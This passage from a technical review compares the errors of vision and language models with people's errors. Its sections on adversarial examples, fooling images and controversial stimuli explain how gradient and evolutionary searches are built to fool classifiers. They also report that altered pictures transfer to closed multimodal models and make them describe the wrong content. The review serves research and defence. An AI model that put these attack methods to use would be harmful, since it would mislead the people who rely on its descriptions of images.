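The students scored higher than the 62% agreement among people, which is possible because Muttenthaler and colleagues scored them against the most common answer. On questions about small differences within a category, the students scored 59% to 63%, slightly below the maximum of 66% possible given how often people disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models had before the training, so it also scored below the students.

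The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On the questions about very different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The training also helped with ordinary tasks. When models had to learn new categories from a single example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people handle better. This result is the most relevant to simple mistakes, although some ImageNet-A photographs are hard for people too. These gains don't show that the trained models' remaining errors are more like people's, because accuracy and similarity judgments don't measure which pictures models and people both get wrong.

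### The trend past human accuracy

A model's accuracy predicts its similarity to people fairly well below the human level but poorly above it. The evidence that similarity actually declines above that level is weaker and comes mainly from monkeys' neurons and pixel maps. On silhouettes, models more accurate than people show no clear trend in either direction.

It is unclear how similar the errors of the strongest models of late 2026 are to people's. The newest models in Athreya and Malladi's comparison, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and LAION-C's published results stop at models from 2024. Predicting a new model's similarity to people from its predecessor or from another task is also risky, because results differed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and between silhouettes and odd-one-out questions.

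For simple mistakes, less similarity to people is not necessarily bad. A model that learns to recognise a dog behind stickers, where most people fail, becomes less like people without making any new errors. Its failure rate on pictures that nearly everyone gets right matters more, and that rate can fall while its error consistency with people also falls.

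## Searching for inputs on which models and people disagree

Instead of relying on a test set to contain a model's mistakes, researchers can search for them directly. Most searches follow the same procedure:

1. Define an objective, a number that is high when an input has the wanted property, such as a high probability for a wrong class.
2. Start from a photograph or from random noise, and change it repeatedly so that the objective rises.
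3. Show the result to people and ask what they see.

With access to a model's weights, researchers can calculate the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the objective. They then change all the pixels at once, each in the direction that improves it. Without the weights, they can use an evolutionary search, which randomly varies an input, keeps the best versions and repeats.

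The main kinds of search differ in their objectives:

| Result | Aim of the search | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Change the model's answer while hardly changing the picture | People still see the original object |
| Fooling image | Make the model confident, whatever the picture looks like | People see no object |
| Controversial stimulus | Make two models give different confident answers | At least one model must be wrong, and people's answers show which |
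| Model metamer | Produce the same activity inside a model as a natural input does | People no longer recognise the input |

### Small changes that alter the answer

An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a model err, usually by a change that people ignore. A typical result is a picture of a school bus that a model labels as an ostrich. To keep the change small, researchers usually limit how far each pixel value can move:

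maximise L(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the original picture, δ is the change, ε is the limit on the change, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. A common method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has moved past the limit, and repeats.

Many tiny changes to a picture can together have a large effect. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose changing any one value by one grey level moves a logit by only 0.0001. If the search picks the direction of every change so that the effects add up, the logit moves by 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.04. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a network can classify a picture correctly under random noise and still misclassify it under a much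 fainter pattern designed to cause an error.

Adversarial training on such pictures, the best-known defence, helps only partly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four ImageNet classifiers trained this way, which were 71.0% to 79.7% accurate on 1,000 ordinary photographs. Their accuracy fell to between 42.2% and 62.3% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to four grey levels out of 255.

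Current multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, also have this weakness. Attackers can't calculate gradients for closed models, but a picture that fools one model often fools others. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to fool open models and found that the changes also affected what GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 reported seeing. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants.

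The models do not always respond in the same way. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) includes a picture of a butterfly that several models described as a person resting in bed with cats. For some altered pictures, models mentioned distortions, and Seed-2.0 described a composite scene. This suggests that the changes may be visible in some of the pictures, so people would have to look at each one before a model's answer could be called a simple mistake. All the models named here are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

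### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement that the picture stay close to a real one. Their evolutionary search kept the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these pictures and changed it at random. The new picture then replaced the stored one for any class in which it scored higher.

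The search could represent a picture in two ways. With direct encoding, it changed every pixel independently, which produced images that looked like television static. With indirect encoding, a small formula calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes.

Within 200 rounds, both versions of the search produced meaningless pictures that a digit classifier with an error rate of only 0.94% on MNIST classified with a median confidence of 99.99%. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence reached only 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, although for 45 classes the search still found a picture with at least 99% confidence. With regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds.

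Many of the patterns contained features typical of the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier only has to learn what separates its classes from one another, so a few such features can be enough for a high score even if the object is missing. These classifiers also had no "none of these" option, so they had to divide all their probability among the known classes.

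Nguyen and colleagues tried adding that option by putting the fooling images in a new class, retraining the networks and searching again. This did not help the digit classifier, even after 15 rounds of retraining. AlexNet's median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of formula into the new class, so it had partly learned to detect how a picture was made rather than whether it contained an object.

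These networks are more than a decade old. A current multimodal model can reply that a picture shows only noise, so the results are weak evidence about how such models handle meaningless pictures.

### Whether people can guess the model's answer

Nguyen and colleagues described their pictures as unrecognisable without testing this. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the patterned pictures and asked them to guess how a machine had labelled each one. Given a choice between the network's label and another picture's label, participants picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

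In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. When Zhou and Firestone simply asked other participants what each picture was, 90% did. Zhou and Firestone also found above-chance agreement for images of static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and three-dimensional objects with misleading textures. They concluded that people and networks use at least some of the same features.

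Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. The 88% is the share of participants, not answers, counted as agreeing with the network. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of participants guessing at random would be counted as agreeing with the network.

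The average participant in the harder version matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, or just under five out of 48. That is well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 participants in the two versions matched it on even half of the pictures. A few pictures accounted for most of the agreement, including one that did look like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48, agreement was no better than chance.

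Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments with different pictures and answer options:

| Pictures and options | Agreement with the network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with three other labels drawn at random | 49.8% | 25% |
| The same patterns, with three other labels that also fit the picture | 28.5% | 25% |
| Static made to fool a digit classifier, with ten digits to choose from | no better than guessing | 10% |
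| New static made to fool ImageNet classifiers, with three pictures to choose from | no better than guessing | 33% |

One pattern was a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano". In the second experiment, the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all involve a glowing orange shape. People could use the colour to rule out a baseball, but not to tell a volcano from these three alternatives. The network's 1,000 classes also included all three, yet it labelled the pattern "volcano" with more than 99% confidence.

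For the 28.5% result, the researchers picked the competing labels by eye to make the choice difficult. Neither 28.5% nor 74% is a general rate of agreement, because both depend on which labels people were offered. Still, the experiments support the narrower conclusion that people can often eliminate some labels, and they are evidence against the idea that people see what the network's confidence suggests.

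Zhou and Firestone's own interpretation is partly compatible with this. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and that these networks' output can't capture the difference because it must be a label. They also doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in a well-known altered picture of a panda, because such changes can be too faint for the eye to see, or even for a monitor to display.

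Pictures that fool many networks are not much easier for people to interpret. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Any two networks agreed on more than 90% of these pictures, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10% when the options included other plausible labels.

### When the change also affects people

Some adversarial changes do influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), people saw altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. The researchers designed the changes to fool several networks at once and to account for the early stages of human vision. People were slightly more likely to answer "dog" when a picture of a cat had been altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. Dujmović and colleagues note that human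 accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks misclassified such pictures with high confidence.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found that such changes to images influence people. The kind of model that guides the changes seems to matter a lot. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used models to change images so as to push people's answers towards a chosen category. This worked when adversarially trained models guided the changes, but changes guided by ordinary models had no targeted effect.

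This complicates the measurement of simple mistakes. A change large enough to affect people may make a picture ambiguous, or even a fair example of the new class, but researchers usually assume that altering a picture does not change its correct answer. In such cases, the human reference should come from people who have seen only the altered picture.

### Making two models disagree

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) avoided the assumption by searching for pictures that two models confidently put in different classes. At least one of the models must be wrong about each picture. People's answers then show which model is closer to human judgment, or that neither is.

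Suppose the search wants model A to see a 7 and model B to see a 3. Each model gives every digit a separate probability, so it can report several digits or none. The score is the smallest of four numbers:

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

If A gives 95% to 7 and 2% to 3, while B gives 90% to 3 and 20% to 7, the numbers are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.80. The score is the lowest of these, 0.80, so a high score requires all four numbers to be high. Golan and colleagues accepted pictures with a score of at least 0.75. They started the search from random noise and followed the gradient.

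| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 | 7 |
| People | 30 | 60 |
| Controversial pictures per person | 720 | 420 |
| Ordinary pictures per person | 100 | 60 |
| Best match with people overall | Analysis by synthesis | Joint energy model |
| Best match on ordinary pictures | Standard classifiers | A standard classifier first trained on ImageNet |

People rated how likely each picture was to contain each digit or type of object. Golan and colleagues correlated every person's ratings with each model's probabilities. When both models were standard digit classifiers, the pictures usually looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong.

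The best models overall were at least partly generative. A standard classifier learns only what separates the classes, while a generative model learns what pictures of each class look like, which helps it give low probabilities to pictures that resemble none of them. The analysis-by-synthesis model has a separate network for each digit and checks how well each one accounts for the picture. The joint energy model combines generative modeling with ordinary classification.

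No model reached the human ceiling, which is how well other people's average ratings predicted a person's ratings. The models' ranking depended on the pictures. On the CIFAR-10 controversial pictures alone, the joint energy model was not significantly better than the two adversarially trained models, and on ordinary pictures standard classifiers did better.

The CIFAR-10 instructions may have affected the results too. In a pilot, some people gave zeros to every artificial picture. According to the supplement to the 2019 preprint of *Controversial stimuli*, the researchers then told participants that every picture contained hints of at least one object, and asked them to give at least 25% to any object a picture suggested. These instructions made the ratings more informative for comparing models, but a poor measure of how many pictures people would find meaningless.

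Reznik and colleagues extended the method to the four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They searched the settings of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, instead of changing pixels directly, because a pixel search had often produced pictures without a recognisable object. They made 1,008 pictures, each with two possible answers from a set of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Ten people judged each picture.

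The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, however human-like they were, because the two always gave opposite answers and people had only those two options, so exactly one classifier matched each choice. The near-equal scores show that none of the four classifiers was clearly more human-like than the others.

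A fairer test used 17 other adversarially trained models that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models did better than guessing but made many errors that people did not, even though their training had made them more resistant to small changes.

A search can also look for pictures that people disagree about. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures of digits generated near the boundary between a model's classes, where people often disagree about the digit too. Such pictures are useful for studying individual differences but can't reveal simple mistakes, which require nearly all people to agree.

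### Different inputs that a model treats as the same

Adversarial examples show that a model is sensitive to something people ignore, but a model can also ignore something people need. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tests for this using model metamers, which are inputs that differ physically but produce almost the same activity at some stage of a model. The name comes from human perception, where two physically different lights can look the same colour.

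To make one, the researchers recorded the activity a(x) that a natural picture x produced at one stage of a network. Then they started from noise and changed it to reduce the relative difference between its activity and that of the picture:

D = ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖a(x)‖

Here x′ is the changing noise, and the vertical bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. Each stage of these networks receives only the output of earlier stages, so if two inputs produce the same activity at one stage, they also produce the same activity at all later stages and the same final answer. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activity matched the original input's much more closely than random pairs of natural inputs match each other, and if the model put the metamer and the original in the same class.

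People sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They recognised metamers made from the networks' early stages, which closely resembled the original pictures. With metamers from the last stages, their accuracy fell to near chance, and many of the pictures looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the originals. Two speech-recognition networks gave a similar result. People had to identify a word in a two-second clip, and metamers from the late stages sounded like noise to them.

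Networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture, still produced metamers that people struggled to recognise. Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognisable, though still less so than natural pictures. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so resistance to small changes is a separate property from the ability to detect important large ones.

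Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than a result of the task. People might have peculiarities of their own, but researchers can't record a person's brain activity in enough detail to make human metamers in the same way. *MAME* describes an alternative that uses people's responses to guide the search.

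### A superhuman Go program

Searches can also find failures in models that are far better than people at a task. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. Their program won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any person.

Human amateurs could beat the attacker. It beat KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not defend the stones until it was too late to save them. A competent player would have noticed the danger much earlier. Human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat superhuman programs with it. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training.

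The blunder resembles a simple mistake if we compare KataGo with Go players instead of people in general. Ordinary opponents have no reason to create such positions, so the blunder would hardly show up in KataGo's results against them. KataGo's worst-case performance was poor even though its average performance was superhuman.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a follow-up study from 2024, tested three defences, including a switch from a convolutional network to a vision transformer. One defended version withstood the original attack, but the attacker was then trained further, with only 8% as much computing as the defence had used, and won again with a slight variation of the same strategy.

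### Failures exist, but how common are they?

A successful search proves that a failure exists, because anyone can run the model on the input and ask people about it. The search does not show how common such inputs are. Suppose 10 out of a million easy pictures fool model A and 100,000 fool model B. A search that follows the gradient might find a picture that fools each model within seconds, although B fails 10,000 times as often.

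Percentages from a search describe selected inputs, so they are not failure rates. Nguyen and colleagues reported a median confidence of 88.1% for the best pictures at the end of their searches, not for typical meaningless pictures. Reznik and colleagues ran 2,688 searches and kept the three most controversial pictures out of every eight, with extra searches where too few qualified. The two targeted classifiers disagree on all 1,008 pictures because the researchers selected the pictures for disagreement.

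Some attack results include a meaningful rate. For the most accurate of the four classifiers, the attack lowered accuracy on 1,000 photographs from 79.7% to 62.3%. So at least 174 of those photographs have a small change that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. This rate measures how many photographs have at least one harmful change, but not what share of the possible changes are harmful. If each value can move by up to four grey levels in either direction, a photograph has around 10¹⁴³⁶⁴⁰ altered versions, and it counts towards the rate if just one of them fools the model. Most of the others may be harmless, since random changes of this size rarely fool a model.

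A search that finds nothing does not prove that a model is safe. The search may have started in the wrong place or stopped too early, and some models have misleading gradients that make them look more robust than they are. Reznik and colleagues used an evolutionary search partly to avoid misleading gradients. The count of 174 photographs is still a minimum, because a better attack might find harmful changes to others.

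How much the frequency of failures matters depends on who chooses the inputs. A person playing KataGo for fun will probably never find the strategy that beats it, but an opponent who knows the strategy can use it in every game. The frequency matters when failures are accidental. To measure it, researchers must either sample inputs without steering towards failures or record how strongly the sampling favours some inputs, so that they can correct for it.

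## Counting how many possible inputs produce each model output

To measure how common a model's failures are, researchers first estimate the output distribution, ρ(z), which is the number of possible inputs for which the model outputs z. For a classifier that tells 1s from 0s, ρ(5) is the number of possible images with a logit of about 5. The count gives every image the same weight, including noise that no user would send. It also doesn't show how many of those images look like a 1, so people still have to score a sample of them.

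### A counting problem from physics

In symbols, the output distribution is:

ρ(z) = Σ δ(z − f(x)), summed over every input x in the input space

Here f(x) is the model's output for x, and δ is 1 if f(x) equals z and 0 otherwise. Logits can take any value, so in practice researchers divide them into bins, for example one for each whole number.

Physicists have long faced a similar problem: counting how many configurations of a system have each energy. This count is called the density of states. A standard example is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, with an energy that depends on how many neighbours point the same way. Only two configurations have the lowest energy, with all magnets up or all down, while an enormous number have energies near the middle of the range.

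Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, pointed out that counting the images that give a classifier each logit is the same problem as counting the configurations that give a physical system each energy. This let them adapt a method physicists already used for systems with too many configurations to list. Because the counts are so large, the method works with their logarithms, S(z) = ln ρ(z), where ρ(z) is the count for logit z.

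### Why simpler sampling fails

A model that outputs the number of white pixels in a 5 by 5 black-and-white image has 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible inputs. Of these, 5,200,300 produce the output 12, 25 produce the output 1, and only one produces the output 0.

Uniform sampling draws images at random. A million draws would include about 155,000 images with 12 white pixels, enough to estimate very accurately how common they are. But the all-black image would have a 97% chance of never appearing. With MNIST-sized images, practically every draw is noise.

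Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling can reach rare images by starting from one image, repeatedly proposing a small change, and accepting or rejecting each change by a rule weighted towards some outputs, such as high logits. The sampler then mostly stays near those outputs. To move between two groups of such images that lie far apart, it has to pass through many images that it nearly always rejects, so it may stay in one group for the whole run. Sampling every output equally often would avoid this, but the rule would have to weight each output in proportion to its rarity, which requires knowing ρ(z) in advance.

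### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Wang and Landau (2001), in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, solved this problem by estimating the counts and using the estimates to steer the sampling at the same time. Applied to images, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the estimated log count S(z) and the number of visits H(z) to 0 for every bin.
2. Propose a random change to the current image, such as a new value for one pixel. The old output is z and the new one is z′.
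3. Accept the change with probability min(1, e^(S(z) − S(z′))). Moves to an output with a lower estimated count always succeed, and moves to one with a higher count often fail.
4. Add a fixed amount, ln f, to S for the bin of the current image, and add 1 to H for that bin. Do this whether or not the image has changed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until H is flat, which means that all bins have had a similar number of visits. Wang and Landau required every bin to have at least 80% of the average.
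6. Set H back to 0, keep S, halve ln f, and return to step 2. Stop when ln f is tiny.

Wang and Landau started with ln f at 1 and stopped when it fell below 10⁻⁸, which takes 27 halvings. The large early updates quickly push the sampler out of common outputs, because each visit to a bin makes the sampler less likely to accept another move into it. Later, smaller updates refine the estimate.

The white-pixel example shows why the sampler comes to visit the outputs equally often. Suppose the estimated counts are correct and each proposal flips one random pixel. From the all-black image, every flip leads to an image with one white pixel, but the sampler accepts the move only one time in 25. From an image with one white pixel, only one flip in 25 leads back to all black, but the sampler always accepts it. Moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent when the sampler spends equal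 time at the two outputs, even though one output has 25 times as many images.

The algorithm gives only ratios between counts, such as 25 to 1. For the Ising model, Wang and Landau set the scale from the fact that exactly two configurations have the lowest energy. For images, the total number of possible images is known, so researchers can scale the counts to add up to it, provided the sampler has covered the outputs that account for nearly all images.

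On a 32 by 32 Ising grid, where exact counts exist, the average error in the log counts was only 0.035%.

### Using the gradient to choose a pixel

Random changes work much less well for a trained classifier. Changing one random pixel of a noise image gives another noise image, and producing anything like a digit would take hundreds of coordinated changes. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the Wang-Landau framework but replaced the random proposals with Gibbs-With-Gradients, which Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Oops I Took A Gradient*.

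Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST-sized image could change to 255 other values. Finding the exact effect of every possible change would mean running the network on 199,920 new images at every step. The gradient gives an approximation of all these effects at once. For a black-and-white image, the estimated effect of flipping pixel i on a score F is:

dᵢ = −(2xᵢ − 1) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 0 for black and 1 for white. The method picks pixel i with probability proportional to e^(dᵢ/2), so it favours promising changes without always choosing the best one. In a model of handwritten digits, pixels at the edge of a stroke are the most likely to change. Choosing pixels uniformly at random would waste most steps on background pixels that should stay black.

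In the version by Liu and colleagues, the score is the negative of S, the log count, so the gradient makes the method more likely to choose changes that lead to rarer outputs. A histogram has no useful slope, so they interpolate between its bins. Suppose the log count falls by 75 for each unit of logit, and changing a particular pixel would raise the logit by 0.1. The score would rise by 7.5, and the method would be e^(7.5/2), or about 43, times as likely to choose this change as one that leaves the logit the same.

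These preferences would distort the counts without a correction. The probability of accepting a move from image x to image x′ is therefore:

A(x → x′) = min(1, e^(S(x) − S(x′)) · q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x))

S(x) is the estimated log count for the bin of image x, q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and q(x | x′) is the probability of proposing the reverse move. Suppose a move lowers S from 100 to 98, and the sampler proposes it 2% of the time but would propose the reverse 0.1% of the time. The acceptance probability is e² × 0.05, or about 37%, whereas the original rule would always accept this move.

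Liu and colleagues also used a different test for flatness. They considered a histogram flat if the difference between its highest and lowest bin counts was smaller than the average bin count.

### Comparing the estimate with a complete count

To check their sampler, Liu and colleagues cropped MNIST's 0s and 1s, shrank them to 5 by 5 pixels and made every pixel black or white. They trained a small convolutional network on these images, and it labelled 99.7% of the test images correctly. They then ran the network on all 33,554,432 possible images and compared the true counts with the sampler's estimates. After scaling, the two histograms matched almost exactly.

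The distribution had one wide peak around a logit of −5, which covered nearly the whole range of outputs. A large peak had been expected near a logit of 0, where the network is unsure, along with two small peaks for the 0s and 1s.

The match is good evidence that the method and its implementation work on small problems. But it can't show that the sampler also works on full-sized digits, because a sampler can visit a large part of a space of 33 million images but practically none of a space of 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images.

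### What the sampler found in a digit classifier

Liu and colleagues next sampled a convolutional network that distinguished full-sized 0s from 1s with a test accuracy of 97.8%. Its output logits ranged from about −55 to 18. Most images were at the negative end, where the network classifies them as 0s with extremely high confidence. A logit of −55 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ that the image is a 1.

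| Logit | What lies there | Estimated rarity compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|
| −55 | Most possible images | – |
| −20 | The lowest logits of real test digits | 10⁸⁶⁹ times rarer |
| 18 | The highest logits sampled | 10²³⁸⁹ times rarer |

The last figure can't be right. There are only about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images, so an output that occurs at all can't be more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ times rarer than another. Either the estimate was still far from its final value, or the method has a bias that didn't appear with the 5 by 5 images. The published counts came from the fifth iteration, whereas Wang and Landau's schedule halves the update 27 times.

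The general shape of the distribution is more credible than the numbers. The original Wang-Landau algorithm, which makes random changes, also found outputs near −55, and random changes mostly produce noise. Anyone with the network could run it on a few thousand random images to check the position of the peak, but there is no equally simple way to check the counts at the positive end.

Liu and colleagues also looked at the sampled images. They collected a group of 200 for every five units of logit, with 50,000 pixel changes between images to make them nearly independent. They found no recognisable digit in the strongly negative groups or in the most positive one. If the 200 images in a group are independent, then at most about 1.5% of the images at those outputs contain a recognisable digit, at the 95% confidence level, and the true share could be far smaller.

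Whether these outputs are errors depends on the network's task. If the task is to decide whether an image is a 1, the network correctly rejects the noise at −55 but wrongly accepts the unrecognisable images at the positive end. If the task is to decide whether an image is a 0 or a 1, both groups are a problem.

The results are also a problem for methods that detect unfamiliar inputs by looking for low confidence, because this network is more confident about typical noise than about any real 0 in its test set. Such methods may still work on the unfamiliar pictures that people send, which are rarely pure noise.

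As in *OMNIINPUT*, images with high logits tended to have a black background, so the network may rely heavily on the background to recognise a 1. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network labels noise as "0" because noise is closer, pixel by pixel, to the 0s than to the 1s, but the average distances differ only slightly (0.312 and 0.324).

### How much faster the gradient makes it

Liu and colleagues ran the original Wang-Landau algorithm on the same network for comparison. It took around 10 days to run 60 million steps, more than 76,000 proposed changes for each pixel, but covered only the logits from about −55 to −53. The version with gradients reached positive logits in its first iteration and covered the whole range from −55 to 18 within two iterations.

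They had confirmed that their copy of the original algorithm worked on a 16 by 16 Ising grid, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. The comparison shows a very large difference in coverage, but it doesn't show that the new version's counts are accurate, or how many times faster it is, because the original never finished.

### Unfinished runs and missing proofs

The sampler worked less well on ResNet-18, a larger standard network that labelled every test image correctly. The first iteration covered logits from about −220 to −33, then stopped at a sharp drop in the counts. Liu and colleagues started a separate run for logits between −30 and 20, where the test digits lie. The sampled images looked similar to those from the smaller network, but the counts were still changing, and the researchers drew no conclusions from these counts.

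There is also no proof that the estimates from the sampler with gradients converge to the true counts as it runs longer. Convergence is difficult to prove even for the original algorithm, because its acceptance rule keeps changing. *Convergence of the Wang-Landau algorithm* (Fort, Jourdain and colleagues, 2012) proves it for a modified version in which the updates shrink on a fixed schedule rather than whenever the histogram becomes flat. *The Wang-Landau algorithm reaches the flat histogram criterion in finite time* (2011) proves that, with one form of the update, the algorithm eventually passes the flatness check and so does not get stuck at one update size forever.

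With gradients, the proposals also depend on the changing estimate. The combination may still work, and a proof of convergence may well be possible. But as Fort and colleagues note about their own result, convergence is only a first step, because it doesn't show that the algorithm is efficient. A sampler that is sure to reach the right counts eventually could still be badly wrong after ten days.

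If ln f halves too quickly, the remaining updates together may also be too small to correct an early error. In *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states*, Belardinelli proposed shrinking the update in proportion to 1/t instead, where t is the time since the start. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so later updates can still correct an error of any size. Liu and colleagues used halving, but they ran so few iterations that it is probably not the main source of error in their counts.

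All of these results come from small networks and two kinds of digit. Liu and colleagues write that larger images, such as those in ImageNet, will require more efficient samplers.

### Parallel tempering for language models

For language models, the same group switched to parallel tempering with histogram reweighting. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to compare pairs of models. The output z is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text, averaged per word piece. Low values mean that the text is likely under the model.

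An ordinary Monte Carlo sampler replaces word pieces at random and visits each text x with a probability proportional to:

p(x) ∝ e^(−z/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the sampler prefers texts with a low NLL. At a low temperature it finds likely texts but easily gets stuck near one of them. At a high temperature it moves freely but mostly finds gibberish. Parallel tempering runs several copies at different temperatures and regularly offers to swap the texts of two copies. If copy 1 is colder than copy 2, they swap with probability:

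min(1, e^((1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(z₁ − z₂)))

The swap always happens if the warmer copy's text has a lower NLL than the colder copy's. The colder copy can then continue from a region it might never have reached by itself.

Histogram reweighting removes the sampler's preference for likely texts after sampling. If h(z) is the number of visits to texts with output z, then ρ(z) is proportional to h(z) · e^(z/T). Suppose a sampler with T = 1 visits texts with an NLL of 2 900 times and texts with an NLL of 5 100 times. Reweighting gives 900 × e² ≈ 6,650 and 100 × e⁵ ≈ 14,840, so there are about 2.2 times as many texts with an NLL of 5, even though the sampler visited them a ninth as often. Researchers can join estimates from different temperatures into one curve if their output ranges overlap.

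The temperatures have to be very low. There are more than 10¹¹⁷ possible texts of 25 word pieces in the vocabulary of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and nearly all are gibberish. At T = 1, the sampler is only about 1,100 times as likely to visit a text with an NLL of 3 as one with an NLL of 10, which is far too little to offset how many more texts have an NLL of 10. At T = 0.01, it is about 10³⁰⁴ times as likely. For these texts, Liu and colleagues used temperatures from 0.01 to about 0.056.

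Liu and colleagues checked the method on sequences of eight digits, of which there are only 10⁸. Two small models learned to generate sequences whose digits add up to a multiple of 30. The researchers counted how many of each model's likely sequences were more likely or less likely under the other model. With the first of these four counts set to 1, sampling gave 0.75, 0.55 and 0.75 for the others, and the true values were 0.72, 0.56 and 0.73. Sampling at T = 1 without reweighting produced too many low-NLL sequences. *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of *OMNIINPUT*, also reports a sampled output distribution very close to the complete count for a similar small model.

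As with the 5 by 5 images, these checks cover only input spaces small enough to list in full. For real language models, researchers can at least repeat the sampling. In one comparison of two sizes of GPT-2 on texts of 100 word pieces, the ratio between two of the counts averaged 29.8 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The results are fairly consistent, but all three runs could have missed the same texts.

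Parallel tempering has the advantage of not having to cover every output. Liu and colleagues looked only at a limited range of negative log-likelihood (NLL), such as 2 to 4 for GPT-2 with 25 word pieces, because texts below this range mostly repeat words and texts far above it are hard to understand. But the total number of texts in such a range is unknown, so the counts can't be checked against a simple total. The largest models they sampled were two 2023 versions of Llama with about 7 billion parameters each.

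### Newer samplers

Sampling takes most of the computing time, so a faster sampler would let researchers study larger models. One way to speed it up is to change many pixels or word pieces in each step. For the revised *OMNIINPUT*, Liu and colleagues adopted the discrete Langevin proposal, a 2022 method that does this.

Two papers on other problems offer further ideas. *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network-Driven Importance Sampling* (2026) describes training a neural network to steer the sampler towards rare events, but the test systems had only 2 and 14 dimensions, compared with 784 for an MNIST image. *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (2026) also covers samplers that use neural networks. Its tests include small molecules, for which the reference results still came from a parallel tempering simulation.

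*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) also applies the Wang-Landau algorithm to neural networks, but it counts weight settings instead of inputs. For networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, it estimates how many settings produce each combination of training error and test error. This can help explain why trained networks work on new data, but it doesn't count the inputs on which any one network fails.

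## Estimating precision and recall over all inputs from a few human labels

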